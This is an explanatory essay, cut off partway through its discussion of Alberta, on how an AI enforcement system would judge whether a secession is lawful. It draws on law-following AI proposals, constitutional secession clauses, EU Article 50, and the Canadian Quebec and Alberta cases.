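# Who decides whether a secession is lawful when an AI system must enforce the answer

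## What would an AI system have to decide before acting against a departing member?

When part of a federation or an international union tries to leave, the two sides usually disagree about whether the law allows it. Courts, governments and treaties differ on the question and often leave it open. Until now, ministers have given the orders in response, and police officers, bank staff and border guards have carried them out or refused. Some proposals for governing AI would give part of this work to AI systems and have them refuse to use force against a member that leaves lawfully. Such a system needs an answer on whether the departure is lawful before it can act.

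In a hypothetical case, a province of a federation holds a referendum, and 54 per cent of voters choose independence. The provincial parliament announces that the province will become a state in thirty days. The federal government calls the vote void and gives three orders to an automated system it runs. The system is to freeze the bank accounts of the provincial government and the vote's organisers, close the road and rail crossings at the provincial boundary, and help the federal police by planning their routes to the provincial ministries and drawing up a list of people to arrest.

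The case is invented, but votes on leaving are not rare. In October 2026, roughly 75 per cent of voters in the Canadian province of Alberta chose to stay in Canada and just under 25 per cent chose to pursue a binding referendum on leaving, according to the preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026).

### The terms

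The union is the larger body that a member wants to leave. It may be a state, a federation or a supranational organisation such as the European Union. The departing member is the province, state, region or country that claims to leave the union.

Secession differs from withdrawal. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada described secession as an attempt by part of a state to leave that state's political and constitutional authority and become a state of its own. Withdrawal is a member state's departure from a treaty or an international organisation, as when the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020. The United Kingdom was a state before and after it left, whereas a seceding province has to become one and takes territory from the union in doing so.

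If an AI system's instructions used the word "unilateral", they would need to define it. On one test, an exit is unilateral if the member declares it without the consent of the union or of its other members. Norway's separation from Sweden in 1905 was consensual because it rested on a negotiated agreement. Unilateral secession is more common than consensual secession and more likely to bring large-scale violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*. The Canadian court used a slightly different test, under which secession is unilateral if it happens without prior negotiation with the federal government and the other provinces. A province that negotiated in good faith for two years, failed to reach an agreement and then left would be seceding unilaterally under the first test but not under the second. The court acknowledged that talks could reach an impasse but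 declined to speculate about what would happen then.

The court also distinguished between starting a constitutional debate, which any province does alone in some sense, and the final act of leaving, which the judges had to assess. In Alberta, a vote for the separatist side would only have led to another referendum. In the hypothetical case, the province has voted and named a date but has not yet left when the orders arrive, so a system that treats the vote as the exit may make a mistake before it reaches any of the harder questions.

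An enforcement AI is an AI system that carries out coercive measures for a public authority or directs others to do so. For example, it might freeze an account itself or send police officers to a building.

### Why anyone would want such a system to refuse orders

A law-following AI is an AI agent that refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when its principal (the person or body it works for) asks it to. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously satisfy them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve the principal loyally and break the law whenever that looks worthwhile for the principal. They care most about constitutional law and the core of criminal law. They do not ask for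 perfect obedience to every statute, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for designing AI agents to obey the law is strongest where the agents stand in for government officials, because the things that restrain officials today would not restrain software. A police officer who carries out an unlawful order may face prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no such fear for itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) questions whether sanctions would deter AI agents at all, since their motivations may differ markedly from those of people and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine until the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI warden does the same thing in an American state with strong sovereign immunity, the prisoner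 can sue nobody.

Their other, political reason is that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to go along, and some of them may not. Replacing them with obedient machines weakens this check. The argument also applies to both sides of a secession dispute, because a federal government that wants to crush a lawful exit and a provincial government that wants to force through an unlawful one both depend on people who might refuse.

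In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are firmest that agents must be law-following when they exercise a government's most coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. This part of the proposal has held up fairly well under criticism. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that more than forty scholars discussed it, often critically, at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, and that few contested the premise that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

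In that report, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to morality as a constraint on AI partly because the law has established procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. This advantage holds well enough for theft or tax, but it looks weaker for secession, because the two sides are often arguing about whether those procedures still bind the departing member.

### Three questions in one order

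The order to freeze accounts raises three separate questions: whether the exit is lawful, whether this act of coercion is lawful, and who has the authority to decide. In political arguments, people tend to treat these as one question, as if a government that proves the vote was void has also proved that it may arrest the organisers.

Even if the federal constitution plainly forbids secession, the government may still need a judge's order before it freezes a private person's account, and a statute before it closes an internal boundary. Stopping the province from spending federal money on the break-up might be a lawful aim, but freezing the organisers' household savings without a hearing might be an illegal means to it. A law-following AI could refuse the freeze on that ground without forming a view about secession. This refusal is probably easier to get right than one based on the legality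 of secession, since rules on asset freezes and arrest tend to be more detailed than rules on leaving, and courts apply them far more often.

Some coercion remains lawful even when the exit is lawful. A state may control its border with a new neighbour, and police may still arrest someone who sets fire to a customs post.

The word "lawful" is also ambiguous. An act such as a unilateral declaration of independence may violate no rule of international law even if the people who perform it have no right to it under that law. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) makes this distinction. The UN General Assembly had asked the court, the principal court of the United Nations, for an opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia, and the court considered only whether the declaration violated international law.

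Philosophers draw a similar line in moral terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group may do nothing wrong by seceding while others remain free to interfere. Others have a duty not to interfere only if the group has a claim-right to secede. This moral distinction does not settle any legal case, but anyone who drafts the instruction "do not use force against a member that lawfully leaves" faces the same choice. If "lawfully" means that no rule forbids the exit, the instruction covers many departures, including some that the union may be legally free to resist. If it means that the member has a legal right to leave, the instruction covers far fewer.

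The third question is who has the authority to interpret the law. In the hypothetical case, the federal government would point to its own lawyers and the province to its parliament. Both might also point to a court, though not necessarily the same one. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a law-following AI should settle what the law requires when the law is uncertain. The options they consider include using the AI's own legal judgment and predicting how a court would decide. This choice matters a great deal for an enforcement AI, because whoever has the authority to interpret the law can also answer the other two questions.

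### Which law applies

At least three bodies of law can bear on an exit: the union's constitution or founding treaty, the departing member's own law (such as a provincial constitution or a referendum act), and international law. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the legality of a unilateral secession must be judged "at least in the first instance" by the domestic law of the state that the unit wants to leave, but it also examined international law. It had been asked which of the two would prevail in Canada if they conflicted, but it found no conflict in Quebec's case and so did not have to rank them.

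In Kosovo's case, the answers differed. Serbia's government annulled the declaration of independence on 14 February 2008, three days before Kosovo's representatives adopted it. The National Assembly of the Republic of Serbia (2008) confirmed the annulment on 18 February. Under the decision, the acts were "invalid and void", without legal effect in Serbia or in the international legal order. In July 2010, the International Court of Justice concluded that the declaration did not violate international law (press release, *Accordance with international law of the unilateral declaration of independence*, 2010).

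Part of this difference arises because the answers rest on different bodies of law. The General Assembly had requested an opinion on international law alone, and the International Court of Justice noted that it could respond without examining any system of domestic law. The declaration could therefore, without contradiction, be void under Serbia's constitution and not prohibited by international law. An enforcement AI told only to follow the law would find two answers, each correct within its own legal system, and would have no basis in that instruction for choosing between them.

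On international law, however, Serbia and the court gave opposite answers to much the same question. Serbia's government relied on the Serbian constitution, but it also held that the declaration violated the United Nations Charter and Security Council Resolution 1244, the 1999 resolution that set the framework for the international administration of Kosovo. The court's answer came 29 months after the declaration. A system ordered to close a boundary in February 2008 would have had to obey or refuse long before then.

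### Where the doubt comes from

Sometimes the texts are unclear or contain no rule. Canada's constitution does not expressly authorise or prohibit secession. The Supreme Court of Canada filled the gap with unwritten principles such as federalism and democracy, and concluded that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the other governments to negotiate. It left the meaning of "clear" to politicians. An AI system could not look up whether 54 per cent is enough in the hypothetical case. Wider reading and better reasoning may reduce such doubt, but they cannot remove it in cases of legal indeterminacy, where the accepted legal sources do not fix one answer.

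A conflict of authorities is a different problem, in which two institutions each claim the final say and give opposite answers. Suppose the federal constitutional court strikes down the referendum act, and the provincial parliament replies that only provincial courts now have jurisdiction over the province. Both texts may be clear, and an AI system could read them correctly and still not know which to obey. A further decision by either institution would only repeat its claim to the final say.

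Lasting control of a territory can also gain legal recognition later, even if it began unlawfully. Lawyers call this principle effectivity. The Supreme Court of Canada compared it to a squatter who may end up owning land if the true owner fails to reclaim it in time. But the court added that later acceptance by other states does not retroactively turn an illegal secession into the exercise of a right.

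This last kind of doubt raises a problem for an enforcement AI that the court had no reason to consider. A union usually closes borders and occupies ministries to prevent a departing member from gaining lasting control. If the system carries out these orders and they work, the member never gains the control that might have changed the law, but if the system refuses, the member may gain it. Instructing the system to wait and see which side ends up in control would not make it neutral, because its decision to act or hold back would affect the outcome.

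## Do constitutions and treaties say whether a member may leave?

An enforcement AI would have its easiest task where the union's founding text states whether and how a member may leave, but few national constitutions do. In *From Catalonia to California*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) classified the constitutions of 190 countries as they stood in 2014. They found 127 with no rule on secession, 32 that banned it implicitly, 25 that banned it explicitly and five that allowed it. The five were Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Sudan and Uzbekistan. These figures add up to 189, leaving one country unaccounted for.

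Ginsburg and Versteeg counted a constitution as allowing secession even if it gave the right to only one region or attached conditions. An explicit ban mentions secession itself, as Myanmar's 2008 constitution does. An implicit ban declares the country indivisible or requires the national legislature to approve any change of territory. They classified every other constitution as silent. Many of those countries have no region that wants to leave, so their drafters had little reason to address secession.

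Weill (2018), in *Secession and the Prevalence of Both Militant Democracy and Eternity Clauses Worldwide*, reached a very different count, finding only 28 of 192 constitutions silent on secession.

| | Ginsburg and Versteeg | Weill |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutions examined | 190 | 192 |
| Silent | 127 (67%) | 28 (15%) |
| Ban secession | 57 (30%) | about 79% |
| Contain a right to secede | 5 | 7 |

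Much of the gap probably comes from what each study treats as a ban. Weill includes constitutions that outlaw political parties which threaten the country's territory, and constitutions whose preambles treat national unity as permanent. Ginsburg and Versteeg discuss the party bans but leave them out of their totals. Studies can also classify the same wording differently. Ginsburg and Versteeg treat a declaration that the country is indivisible, such as the one in Spain's constitution, as an implicit ban, but ConstitutionMaking.org's *Accession and Secession* (2009) counts it as an explicit one. A developer who gave an AI system a table of countries that permit secession would be passing on one study's definition of a ban, perhaps without knowing it.

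Weill's higher figure is probably the better guide to how a national court would rule on a unilateral exit. American courts found a ban in a constitution that does not mention secession, and Weill reports that the constitutional courts of Italy and Germany ruled out independence votes in Veneto (2015) and Bavaria (2016). The figure is less useful for an exit the union agrees to, since a ban on separatist parties does not settle whether a negotiated departure would be void.

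Weill also found 42 constitutions, including Ukraine's, that make the country's territory inviolable but set out a procedure for changing it. Weill (2022) explains in *“We the Territorial People” and the Russia-Ukraine War* that Article 2 of Ukraine's constitution makes the territory indivisible and Article 157 forbids any amendment that would violate this, but Article 73 lets a national referendum alter the territory. Whichever article prevails, a region cannot leave by its own vote. Ukraine's Constitutional Court relied on this when it tried to stop the Crimean referendum in March 2014. An AI system would have to resolve the contradiction only if the whole country voted to let a region go.

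Unclear constitutions may themselves contribute to violence. Ginsburg and Versteeg compared their data with earlier studies of secessionist movements and found more secessionist violence where the constitution was silent or banned secession only implicitly, though the movements there were no more likely to succeed. Explicit bans were associated with lower popular support for secession, and rights to secede with more break-ups and less violence. These are correlations across countries, and Ginsburg and Versteeg do not claim that the clauses caused the differences. For example, politicians in a country already close to a violent break-up may be unable to agree on a clear clause.

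### Nevis and Scotland

The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands and about 46,000 people, has an unusually precise secession clause. The Nevis Island Administration's *Separation of Nevis from Saint Christopher* reproduces the clause, section 113, which lets the Nevis legislature take the island out of the federation. At least ninety days must pass between the secession bill's introduction and its second reading. Two-thirds of the elected members of the Nevis Assembly must vote for the bill, and then two-thirds of those who cast valid votes in a referendum on the island must approve it. The Assembly must have had a full proposal for Nevis's future constitution for six months before the referendum, and the voters must have had it for ninety days.

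On 10 August 1998, 61.7 per cent of voters in Nevis chose to leave the federation (Lecours 2026, *Saint Kitts and Nevis*). The result was only a few hundred votes short of the majority that section 113 of the constitution required, so Nevis stayed (Corbett and Byron 2024, *Secessionism in Nevis*). An AI system instructed to respect lawful exits would only have had to compare the result with that threshold, whereas in Canada it would have had to decide whether 61.7 per cent was a "clear" majority.

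Weill sees such thresholds as a way to permit secession in theory while making it nearly impossible in practice. The 1998 referendum failed only narrowly, which suggests that this view is overstated, at least for Nevis. No second referendum has taken place. Lecours attributes this partly to the high threshold, but also to better treatment of Nevis by the federal government, rivalry between the island's two parties, and the growing similarity between the economies of Nevis and St Kitts.

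The clause also has the president of the Nevis Assembly certify that Nevis has followed the procedure, and no court may question the certificate. The Supervisor of Elections, who runs the referendum, separately certifies the result. An officer of the departing member therefore has the final say on whether the procedure was followed. If the Assembly had the constitutional proposal for four months and the president certified that it had it for six, no court could correct this. An enforcement AI that checked whether the certificate was accurate would be doing something the constitution forbids judges to do.

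The Scottish Parliament has only the powers that the Scotland Act 1998 gives it, and it cannot make law that "relates to" the Union of Scotland and England. Scotland held an independence referendum in 2014 after an order under the Act temporarily lifted that limit. In 2022 the Scottish Government wanted another referendum, but the UK government would not agree to a new order. The Lord Advocate, the Scottish Government's senior law officer, doubted that a referendum bill would be lawful without such an order, so she asked the UK Supreme Court, which ruled before any second vote.

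The UK government's lawyers wanted the judges to decline to hear the case, partly because no bill was before the Scottish Parliament yet. The court took it because the question was of public importance and needed an authoritative ruling. More than half of the judgment deals with whether to hear the case, according to the constitutional lawyer Sionaidh Douglas-Scott.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues* (2022), the Lord Advocate argued that a referendum on Scottish independence would be advisory and would not itself end the Union. The judges held that practical effects count as well as legal ones. A lawful vote would have important political consequences for the Union whatever its legal force, so the referendum bill had more than a loose connection with the Union and the Scottish Parliament could not pass it. The Scottish National Party, which formed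 the Scottish Government, relied on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political status. The judges adopted the Canadian court's view that international law gives a right to independence, at best, to colonies, oppressed peoples and groups denied meaningful access to government, and found that Scotland was none of these.

The judgment came six weeks after the hearing. The Scottish Government accepted it and dropped the referendum it had planned for October 2023. An AI system asked in December 2022 whether Scottish officials could spend public money on that referendum could have used the judgment to answer. But because the ruling was mainly about who may call a vote, it would have been much less help to a system ordered to freeze accounts or close roads after a declaration of independence.

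### Ethiopia's "unconditional" right

Article 39 of the constitution of Ethiopia (1994) gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an "unconditional right to self-determination, including the right to secession", but sets conditions for leaving. Two-thirds of the group's legislative council must approve the demand. The federal government must organise a referendum within three years of receiving the council's decision, and a majority must vote to leave. The federal government must then transfer its powers to the council, and the two sides must divide their assets as the law prescribes.

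This right belongs to peoples, and several of them may live in one state of the federation, so it is not obvious who holds it. The constitution defines a people as a group with a common culture or similar customs, a mutually intelligible language, a belief in a common identity, a "common psychological make-up" and a mostly continuous territory. If the parliament of a mixed state voted to leave, opponents could argue that it was not the council of any one people. A minority in that state could also claim the right for itself, to leave separately or to stay. An AI system could easily count the votes in the council, but it would have no reliable way to determine whether a group shares a psychological make-up.

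The procedure also depends on the federal government, which has the strongest reason to obstruct it. Article 39 provides no remedy if the three years pass without a referendum. The group could argue from the text that an unconditional right cannot depend on its opponent's goodwill, and the government could reply, also from the text, that the right takes effect only after a referendum.

Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. Article 47 lets a people form a new state inside the federation through nearly the same steps as secession, with one year for the referendum instead of three. The council of the Sidama people in southern Ethiopia asked for a state in July 2018. The year ran out without a vote, people died in clashes, and the referendum took place in November 2019. The Sidama got their state. Hussein and Fessha (2024) find that the recent demands from the south have shown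 how hard this right is to put into practice.

Article 62 of Ethiopia's constitution has the House of the Federation, a chamber whose members represent the country's peoples, decide disputes over self-determination and secession. But the chamber is a political body of the union. In September 2020 it declared a regional election in Tigray void, and Tigray's government held the election anyway. War broke out two months later. The election was only one cause of the war, and Tigray had not seceded, but the chamber's authority was of little use once one side stopped accepting it. Ginsburg and Versteeg think that political force, more than law, has kept Ethiopia together.

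### Leaving the European Union

Withdrawal from a treaty is easier to provide for than secession, since no territory changes hands. Weill, who thinks secession from a state requires a break with its constitution, accepts that a member can leave a union founded on a treaty without one. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the steps:

1. A member state may decide to withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements".
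2. It notifies the European Council, which consists mainly of the member states' leaders, of its intention.
3. The EU negotiates a withdrawal agreement with the state. The other governments approve it by a qualified majority, after the European Parliament has consented.
4. The EU treaties cease to apply to the state when the agreement enters into force or, if there is none, two years after the notification. The European Council can extend the two years, but only unanimously and with the departing state's agreement.
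5. A state that has left and wants to return must apply like any other candidate.

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union makes it lawful for a member state to leave unilaterally. The other members have a say over the terms but cannot stop the exit. Very few national constitutions make unilateral exit lawful.

The clause leaves open what a state's constitutional requirements are and who checks that the state has met them. This mattered in the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution. After the referendum of June 2016, ministers intended to notify the European Council under the Crown's traditional power over treaties, without an Act of Parliament. Gina Miller challenged this in court. In January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* that ministers needed an Act first. Parliament had made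 EU law a source of British law in 1972, and withdrawal would remove that source along with rights that depended on it. The court also held that ministers did not legally need the consent of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. It said the referendum's force was "political rather than legal" until Parliament acted on it, and repeated those words in the Scottish case. Parliament passed a short Act in March 2017, and the government gave notice on 29 March.

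Article 50 also does not state whether a government may take its notice back. Both sides in *Miller* assumed that it could not, and the judges proceeded on that assumption without endorsing it. Members of the Scottish, UK and European parliaments then raised the question in Scotland's Court of Session, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union because it concerned the meaning of an EU treaty. In *Wightman* (December 2018), the EU court held that a state may revoke its notice on its own. It must do so in writing, unconditionally, and by a decision that meets its own constitutional requirements, before a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, without one, before the negotiating period ends. The EU's Council and Commission had argued that revocation needed the unanimous consent of the European Council. The court disagreed because a state notifies an "intention", which is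 not yet final, and because the treaties should not force a state out against its will.

The two courts' rulings did not conflict, because each court answered a question about its own law. The British court decided what UK law required before notice could be given, and the EU court decided what the notice did under the treaty. But if ministers had sent the letter in the autumn of 2016, the EU would have held a notice that the British court was about to find unlawful, a case Article 50 does not provide for. The two-year withdrawal period would already have been running when the UK's highest court held that nobody had the power to start it.

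Article 50 does settle which law applies until a member leaves, which would help an enforcement AI a great deal. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the referendum and after three extensions. The treaties applied in full until that day, so a system checking goods at a British port would have known which customs rules to use while politicians and judges argued about the exit.

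### Treaties without an exit clause

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main international agreement on how treaties work, covers treaties that have no rule on leaving. A state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The notice period is simple to apply, but the two exceptions require someone to interpret the drafting history or decide what kind of treaty it is. At the extremes, lawyers tend to agree that a state can usually leave an alliance but cannot withdraw from a treaty that fixes a boundary. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that neither exception applied and that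 no party could withdraw.

The United Nations Charter has no exit clause. The delegates who drafted it in 1945 left one out deliberately, but they also adopted a statement that the organisation would not compel a member to stay if the member felt obliged to leave because of exceptional circumstances. In January 1965, Indonesia told the Secretary-General that it was withdrawing "at this stage and under the present circumstances". It objected that Malaysia, with which it was in armed conflict, had taken a seat on the Security Council.

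Indonesia's withdrawal was probably invalid by the standard of Article 56, though the article did not yet exist and can serve only as a test. The 1945 statement is good evidence that the members meant to allow withdrawal in exceptional circumstances, but a rival's seat on the Council hardly seems exceptional enough, and Britain objected on that ground at the time. Indonesia also gave far less than the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires.

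In 1965, UN officials carried on as though Indonesia had left the UN. In September 1966, after a change of leadership in Jakarta, Indonesia announced that it would "resume full cooperation". The president of the General Assembly then suggested that the absence had been a pause in cooperation, not a withdrawal. No member objected, and Indonesia took its seat again without applying for admission. An AI system classifying Indonesia in mid-1965 would have had good reason to record it as a former member, but fifteen months later the UN itself adopted the opposite view.

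### What a better clause could settle

Drafters can set the required majority before anyone votes. The 2003 charter of the union between Serbia and Montenegro let either state leave after three years, following a referendum. The EU then brokered a threshold of 55 per cent for Montenegro's 2006 vote. In that vote, 55.5 per cent chose to leave, and Serbia accepted the result. Without an agreed threshold, such a close result would have made a long dispute likely. In the hypothetical province, where 54 per cent voted to leave, an agreed threshold would have settled whether that majority was large enough.

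An exit clause can also set a notice period and state which law applies until that period ends, as Article 50 does. It can also name a judge. Ginsburg (2018), in a brief on secession for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, points out that even an explicit right to leave needs someone to confirm that the member has met the conditions. A clause could add a deadline for the ruling and specify what happens if the union refuses to organise the vote, which would close the largest gap in Ethiopia's Article 39. These provisions would give an enforcement AI something definite to check, such as a vote count, a date or a signed ruling.

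Drafters of a secession clause cannot make a departing member keep accepting it. The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to secede but set out no procedure. Weill recounts that when Mikhail Gorbachev's government finally required a two-thirds majority in a referendum, most of the republics that held votes ignored the requirement. Weill concludes from cases like this that people who deny that they belong to the union's sovereign people will not look to the union's constitution for permission to leave. That seems too strong as a rule, since the secessionists of Nevis accepted defeat under section 113 and the Scottish Government accepted the ruling of a UK court. But more precise wording will not help where a departing member's leaders do take the position Weill describes.

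## What did Canada's Supreme Court decide about Quebec, and why is it still disputed?

Canada's constitution has no clause on secession, so the Supreme Court of Canada relied on general principles in its 1998 opinion on Quebec. The judges held unanimously that a province cannot lawfully leave on its own, but that the rest of the country must negotiate if the province's people clearly vote to leave. Governments have argued ever since about what counts as a clear vote and who may judge it. In Alberta, where separatists tried to force a referendum in 2025 and 2026, judges also had to consider the First Nations, the Indigenous peoples whose treaties with the Crown cover the province.

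### The vote behind the case

On 30 October 1995, Quebec's government asked voters whether the province should become sovereign after it had made Canada a formal offer of a new economic and political partnership. The Yes side got 49.4 per cent and lost by about 54,000 votes out of some 4.7 million. Quebec's leaders had been ready to declare independence even if talks on the partnership failed, and the federal government wanted a ruling on that plan before anyone called another referendum.

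In September 1996 the federal government asked the Supreme Court three questions. The first was whether Quebec's legislature or government could take the province out of Canada unilaterally under the Canadian constitution. The second was whether international law gave them a right to do so, and the third was which law would prevail if the two conflicted. The court answered no to the first two, so it didn't have to decide the third.

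Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed an independent lawyer, called an amicus curiae, to argue against the federal government. He objected that the questions were speculative, political and premature. The judges replied that on a reference (a request for a legal opinion) they give advice and do not settle anyone's rights, so they could answer only the legal part of each question.

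The Centre for Constitutional Studies notes in *Reference re: Secession of Québec, in Context* that advisory opinions like this one are not technically binding. Canadian governments and judges nonetheless treat them as law, and the court described the duties it had identified as "binding obligations under the Constitution". An AI system that ranked legal sources only by their formal force could place this opinion below an ordinary trial judgment, which almost any Canadian lawyer would call a mistake.

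### How the judges got from silence to a duty

To fill the gap in the constitution, the judges relied on four unwritten principles that they thought the written text takes for granted:

- Federalism means that a province and the country as a whole can each have a legitimate majority, and neither outranks the other.
- Democracy gives weight to a clear vote, but it also requires continuing discussion and attention to dissent.
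- Constitutionalism and the rule of law mean that governments must act under the constitution, which sets out whose agreement they need to change it.
- Respect for minorities covers language and religious groups and also Aboriginal peoples, whose existing rights the constitution has expressly protected since 1982.

The case against unilateral secession is that a province's departure would change how part of Canada is governed. This requires a constitutional amendment, and an amendment requires negotiation. The amicus and others argued that because the constitution's authority comes from the people, a majority vote in one province could override it. The court rejected this argument because the province's earlier representatives had bound it to rules that define which majority must agree to such a change.

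The court inferred the duty to negotiate from the right of each member of the federation to propose constitutional amendments. If one member makes a legitimate proposal, the others must discuss it. A referendum has no direct legal effect, but a clear vote to leave makes the province's proposal legitimate and so obliges the federal government and the other provinces to negotiate.

The judges then ruled out two extreme positions. Quebec could not treat secession as settled and discuss only the details, since "that would not be a negotiation at all", and the other governments could not act as if the vote had not happened. The talks would have to cover the national debt, Quebec's borders and the rights of minorities inside and outside Quebec. The law would not guarantee that the talks ended in secession.

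The written constitution lets a provincial legislature start an amendment but does not oblige anyone to discuss it, so the duty to negotiate rests on the judges' reading of constitutional principles. An AI system asked in 1997 to forecast the ruling might well have predicted that the court would reject unilateral secession, but it would have had much less basis for predicting this duty. The federal government welcomed the opinion because it rejected unilateral secession, and Quebec's separatist government welcomed it because it required talks if the separatists won a referendum.

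### What the court left to politicians

The judges called a "clear" majority a qualitative matter and set no required percentage. Both the referendum question and the level of support had to be free of ambiguity, and only "political actors" could decide whether they were. The court did not say whether these actors were the federal Parliament, Quebec's legislature, all the provincial governments or some combination.

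The court also declined to supervise the negotiations. It thought the difference between defending one's own interests strongly and ignoring the other side's "defies legal analysis". It also reasoned that judges would not have all the negotiators' information, and that courtroom methods are poorly suited to finding out what happened in political talks. Elected representatives would have to carry out the duty to negotiate, and voters would judge how well they did.

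The court also declined to say, without a real case before it, which procedure for amending the constitution a secession agreement would have to follow. Some amendments need the federal Parliament and seven provinces with at least half the population of all the provinces, while others need every province. If secession needs unanimity, Prince Edward Island, with fewer than 200,000 people, could block a deal that Ottawa and Quebec had both accepted.

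The court said little about what would happen if talks failed, except that secession requires a negotiated constitutional amendment. On the most natural reading, a province that cannot get an agreement cannot lawfully secede, however well it behaved. The judges expected some pressure from abroad, because other countries would be more likely to recognise Quebec if it had negotiated properly and met "unreasonable intransigence".

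The one firm rule an enforcement AI could take from the decision is that a declaration of independence without prior negotiation violates Canadian law. But the federal government also has a duty to negotiate, and no court will check whether it has met that duty. An AI could therefore help Ottawa act against a province when Ottawa had itself broken the constitution by refusing to negotiate, and no court would have ruled on the breach.

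### Two laws on what counts as clear

In 2000, Canada's Parliament and Quebec's National Assembly each passed a law to settle what the Court had left undecided, and each gave its own side the power to decide.

The federal Clarity Act gives the House of Commons thirty days after a provincial government releases a referendum question on secession to decide whether the question is clear. A question is unclear if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or if it mixes independence with other options such as a partnership with Canada. The 1995 question would probably have failed for the second reason. If the House finds the question unclear, the federal government may not negotiate, whatever the result.

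After a Yes vote, the House decides whether the majority is clear. It must consider the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant, as well as the views of others, including the other provinces and Aboriginal peoples. The Act sets no threshold. Even after a clear vote, no federal minister may propose the amendment until the negotiations have dealt with assets and debts, borders, and the rights of minorities and Aboriginal peoples.

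Ministers justified this role for the House of Commons in the preamble to their *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (1999) by arguing that it is the only institution elected to represent all Canadians. The preamble cites three paragraphs of the Supreme Court's opinion. Those paragraphs leave the judgement to political actors and elected representatives, without mentioning the House. Parliament's reading is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to read them as giving Quebec's own legislature at least an equal say.

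Under section 4 of Quebec's law, still usually called Bill 99, an option wins a Quebec referendum with 50 per cent of the valid votes plus one. Other sections state that only the Quebec people may choose the province's political status, and that no other parliament or government may constrain their democratic will. Keith Henderson, a former leader of Quebec's pro-Canada Equality Party who had taken part in the 1998 case, challenged the law in court in 2001, arguing that it claimed a power to secede unilaterally.

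Quebec's Superior Court upheld the challenged sections in 2018, and the Quebec Court of Appeal did the same in April 2021, twenty years after the challenge began. The appeal judges upheld the sections by interpreting the law narrowly, as operating within the Canadian constitution and not authorising a unilateral departure. Section 4 determines which option has won a referendum held under Quebec law, but not whether the majority is clear enough to oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate.

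The ruling removed the direct contradiction between the two laws, but they can still conflict in practice. Suppose Quebec holds a referendum on a plain question about independence, and 52 per cent vote Yes. Under Bill 99, the Yes side has won, and the premier can announce a mandate to seek independence. Under the Clarity Act, the result still depends on the House of Commons. The Yes vote would represent about 47 per cent of eligible voters if turnout was 90 per cent, and about 36 per cent if turnout was 70 per cent. In either case, the House could accept or reject the result without breaking the Act.

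If the House of Commons found the referendum question or the majority unclear, the Clarity Act would bar the federal government from opening talks, while Quebec's government would argue that Ottawa had a constitutional duty to open them. The Supreme Court has said that judges should not decide whether a majority is clear. Judges might still have to decide whether the Act gives one political actor too much weight, but no such case has reached a final ruling.

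Suppose that Quebec declares independence the following month and Ottawa orders an automated system to freeze the provincial government's accounts. The system could conclude that the declaration is unlawful in Canadian law without deciding whether 52 per cent is a clear majority, because Quebec has left without negotiating. It could not conclude that Ottawa had kept to the constitution, because that depends on whether the majority was clear. The same would be true of the 54 per cent in the hypothetical province. An instruction to check only the departing member's conduct would therefore be much easier to follow than one to check both sides, but it would build the union's advantage into the system.

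### Alberta's treaties

The Supreme Court mentioned Aboriginal peoples several times in 1998 without settling what their rights would mean for secession. It thought it did not need to, because Quebec had no right to leave unilaterally and negotiators would have to take Aboriginal interests into account. The issue had already come up in 1995, when the Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote days before the referendum and more than 96 per cent chose to stay with Canada.

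The issue returned in Alberta, where the Citizen Initiative Act lets voters petition for a referendum on a constitutional question. In July 2025 Mitch Sylvestre, a businessman who leads a separatist campaign, applied to start a petition on making Alberta a sovereign country. At the time, the Act barred any proposal that contravened certain sections of the Constitution Act, 1982. These include the Charter, Canada's bill of rights, and section 35, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. The chief electoral officer, who runs Alberta's elections independently of the government, asked the province's trial court whether the proposal was allowed.

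On 5 December 2025, Justice Colin Feasby ruled that Alberta's independence would contravene both the Charter and the treaties with First Nations. According to the law firm Fasken's *Secession Referendum Halted* (2026), the first of his two main points about the treaties was that secession would remove Canada as the treaty partner without the First Nations' agreement. First Nations made Treaties 7 and 8 with the Crown in the nineteenth century, and Canada now owes the Crown's obligations. An independent Alberta would be a foreign state and could not take over those obligations. Miller and Danyluk (2026), two lawyers writing about the case, say Alberta could take over the treaties only if the First Nations that signed them agreed.

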